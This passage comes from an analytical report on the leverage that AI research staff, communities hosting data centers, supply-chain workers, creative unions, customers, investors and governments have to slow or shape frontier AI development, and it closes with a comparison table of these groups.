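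In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources described debates but no refusals to work. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security work, but the article does not link the delay to staff pressure.

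### When AI does the research

Employees' power to stop work shrinks if AI can do the work without them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. Three more figures followed in the autumn:

| Company and month | Figure | Main limit as a measure of replaceability |
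|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | Engineers still decided what to build and reviewed the results |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude led 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% in February | People supervised the work, and the company's own models supplied the ratings |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March | Covers short tasks that staff chose to hand over |

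The figure for code is the largest but the least useful for predicting the effect of a walkout. If one engineer now directs work that used to take ten, losing that engineer may hurt the company more than before. OpenAI's figure is more relevant because it measures work that AI finished without help. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which suggests that a company could keep an existing run going during a strike. They succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

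How much a walkout would reduce research output depends on more than the share of researchers who leave or the share of tasks AI can do. Suppose that 80 percent of a developer's researchers walk out and that AI can do half of the research tasks alone. If the tasks are independent, output falls by 40 percent. If every project also needs work that only people can do, output falls by about 80 percent. The loss could be smaller if computing power is what limits research, because the people who stayed could use AI agents to run experiments on the chips their colleagues left idle.

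The figures suggest that a small loyal group could keep a company going for longer than it could have a year earlier, but they do not show that developers could replace their researchers today. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so staff who might consider a strike have more leverage now than they are likely to have later.

Automation does less to weaken a resignation like Coxon's. Anthropic could easily spare one recent hire, but his departure mattered because the public believed someone who had seen the work and given up money to speak. Speaking out is risky, however, because the online campaign that Johnston traced also targeted former employees who warn about AI.

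### Communities that host data centers

AI developers need land, electricity and permits for their data centers, and local governments can refuse some of these. Residents can organize through neighborhood groups and council meetings without risking their jobs or giving up much else. The number of active opposition groups in the United States rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

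Two organizations publish most of the counts of affected projects. The figures for 2025 come from another Fortune article (2026), and the next two rows come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The last row comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period | Counted by | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
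| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | At least 48 blocked or stalled | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 stopped | $64 billion |

The last row cannot be compared with the others, because Relae counts only projects that opponents stopped. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports seven such projects for the same quarter of 2025. Of the sixteen in 2026, local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch called the surge in early 2026 a structural shift, but its count fell by 40 percent in the next quarter. Its free summary does not explain how it attributes a delay to opposition.

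Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, searched trackers, local news and meeting records for AI projects that opponents had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026 (Gutierrez 2026, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*). It left out projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid. It found 46 projects in 20 states, worth between $137 billion and $172 billion, but does not claim to have found them all. The study has no comparison group of projects that went ahead, so it cannot show how often opposition succeeds. Relae also advises companies on community relations, which gives it a reason to stress the risk.

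Governments have begun to restrict data centers before developers apply to build them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where nobody had proposed a project. New York has imposed the first statewide moratorium on new large data centers, and the governor of Texas ordered a pause on grid connections. Seventeen ballot measures on data centers advanced during the 2026 election cycle. This fits Piven's view that protest works by making politicians fear losing voters, although Data Center Watch finds little evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

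Stopping a project does not necessarily stop the capacity from being built. In August 2025 Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a large data center, denying it city water. The developer switched to a design that needed far less water and continued under county rules. That October Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but said it would look for another nearby, and it was already building a large complex in the next village. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. The township had settled a lawsuit brought by the developer.

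Nobody has tracked enough developers from site to site to show how much capacity just moved elsewhere. Gutierrez finds that successful opponents lived mostly in places near the national average for income and race, and that almost none lived in poorer communities with more nonwhite residents. Projects may therefore move to communities that are less able to refuse them.

The cancellations were also small compared with planned growth. Projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Forecasters expect American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. Comparing one year's cancellations with demand a decade later understates their importance, but it still suggests that local refusal has raised costs more than it has limited AI.

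Construction may also fall behind for reasons unrelated to protest. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a forecast that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because power and grid equipment are in short supply. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data center construction, disputes similar claims about American projects but agrees that some are late.

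Residents' aims only partly overlap with those of AI safety groups. The opponents Gutierrez studied complained most consistently about secrecy, including nondisclosure agreements and hidden end users. Water and electricity bills are other common concerns. A developer that paid for its own power and negotiated openly could satisfy many opponents without making its models safer.

### Workers elsewhere in the supply chain

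A few companies make the machines and chips that AI depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most leading AI chips. Replacing either company would take many years, so their workers could in principle stop AI's growth more completely than researchers at any one developer could.

Chip workers have shown no sign of wanting to withhold cooperation from AI development. The nearest example is a strike over pay in July 2024 at Samsung, a major maker of memory chips. It was the first in the company's history, and the union called it indefinite. Samsung reported no disruption to production, which suggests that a highly automated factory can run for some time with fewer people. Workers returned within about a month without a deal.

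Electricians and other construction workers are in short supply, which gives them bargaining power over anyone in a hurry to build. But data centers provide them with well-paid work, and building trades unions have generally supported the projects. The American ban on secondary boycotts would also make it hard for an electricians' union to strike a contractor over how an AI developer trains its models.

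Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and screen violent material, often through contractors in countries with low wages. Developers need this work, but they can quickly move most of it elsewhere. In 2019 a Facebook contractor in Nairobi fired Daniel Motaung after he tried to organize a strike among its content moderators. Moderators and data workers in the city formed a union in 2023. In 2024 a labeling platform owned by Scale AI abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya. Specialists such as doctors or programmers who rate answers in their fields are harder to replace, but they usually work alone and seldom depend on the income, so they have had little reason to organize.

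### Writers, actors and customers

Hollywood is the best example of organized workers winning written limits on AI. In 2023, film and television writers struck for 148 days and actors for 118. The studios could not easily replace them, because the unions represented nearly everyone qualified to do the work. The writers' contract prevents studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The actors won rules requiring consent and payment for digital copies of their faces and voices. Video game performers won similar protections in 2025 after a strike of nearly eleven months.

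These strikes pressured studios, which buy AI tools, but left AI developers free to keep improving their models. Developers need writers' work as training data, but they already have copies of most of it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, after the judge ruled that training on books could be lawful. Authors won payment for past use but have not been able to remove what the models learned.

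Customers can leave an AI company more easily than workers can. After OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, a boycott campaign urged people to cancel ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app rankings. OpenAI soon added limits on domestic surveillance to the agreement. The boycott may have contributed, though OpenAI's own employees were also pressuring the company.

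A boycott of this kind is well suited to changing one company's conduct, because customers can switch to a competitor. But it does little to slow the industry, since people who leave ChatGPT for Claude move their money from one frontier developer to another. Businesses that have built AI into their products would also find it harder to quit than an individual with a monthly subscription.

### Investors and governments

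Most frontier developers spend far more than they earn, so they need a steady supply of outside money. A few large investors could coordinate easily, but they would give up a potentially enormous return, and others are usually ready to replace them. No major investor has clearly cut off a frontier developer over safety. The statement against Anthropic in November 2026 did not stop the company's share sale the next day. Shareholders who object after investing may have little say. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the two founders hold a majority of the votes.

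Governments have the strongest means of withholding cooperation, and some have used them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines there. No other supplier could fully replace what these controls withheld. But the controls were meant to preserve a national advantage, and pursuing that aim can speed up a race as easily as slow it. Governments can also reverse them, as when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before.

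The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could not slow everyone's AI development at once, so they were in effect asking the US government to help create a way to do it. That September, Johnston reports, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX." Staff who want the government to act may therefore depend on voters, whose cooperation politicians need. So far, voters have organized more effectively against data centers than against the risks that worry AI researchers.

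### Comparing the groups

In the table, "actual" means that members of the group have refused something, even if for reasons unrelated to AI safety. "Inference" means that the estimate of the group's leverage is based on its position in the industry.

| Group | What developers need | Speed of replacement | Ability to act together | Cost of refusing | Won so far | Evidence | Match with AI safety aims |
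|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Skill in building models | Slow, but getting faster | High within a company | Pay, shares, career | End of Google's Maven contract; Altman's return | Actual, plus threats | Mixed |
| Host communities | Land, permits, power | Moderate; developers can try other sites | High locally | Lost tax revenue and jobs | Canceled projects, moratoria | Actual | Partial |
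| Chip workers | Chips and chipmaking machines | Very slow for whole companies | Moderate | Wages | Nothing on AI | Actual over pay; inference for AI | None so far |
| Construction workers | Data centers | Slow during shortages | High where unionized | Well-paid work | Nothing on AI | Inference | Mostly opposed |
| Writers and actors | Training data, much of it already collected | Slow for studios; past work remains available | High | Months without pay | Contract limits on studios' use of AI | Actual | Partial |
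| Data workers | Labels and ratings | Fast for routine work | Low | Dismissal | A union in Nairobi; few concessions | Actual | Weak; mostly pay and conditions |
| Customers | Revenue | Fast for individuals | Low, except in brief campaigns | Low for individuals | Possibly OpenAI's revised Pentagon terms | Actual | Partial |
| Investors | Money for chips and staff | Fast while others want to invest | Moderate | Lost returns | No clear case | Inference | Usually opposed |
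| Governments | Chips, power, legal permission | Very slow for chips | High within a country, low between countries | Lost growth or advantage | Export controls, pauses on construction | Actual | Depends on the government's purpose |
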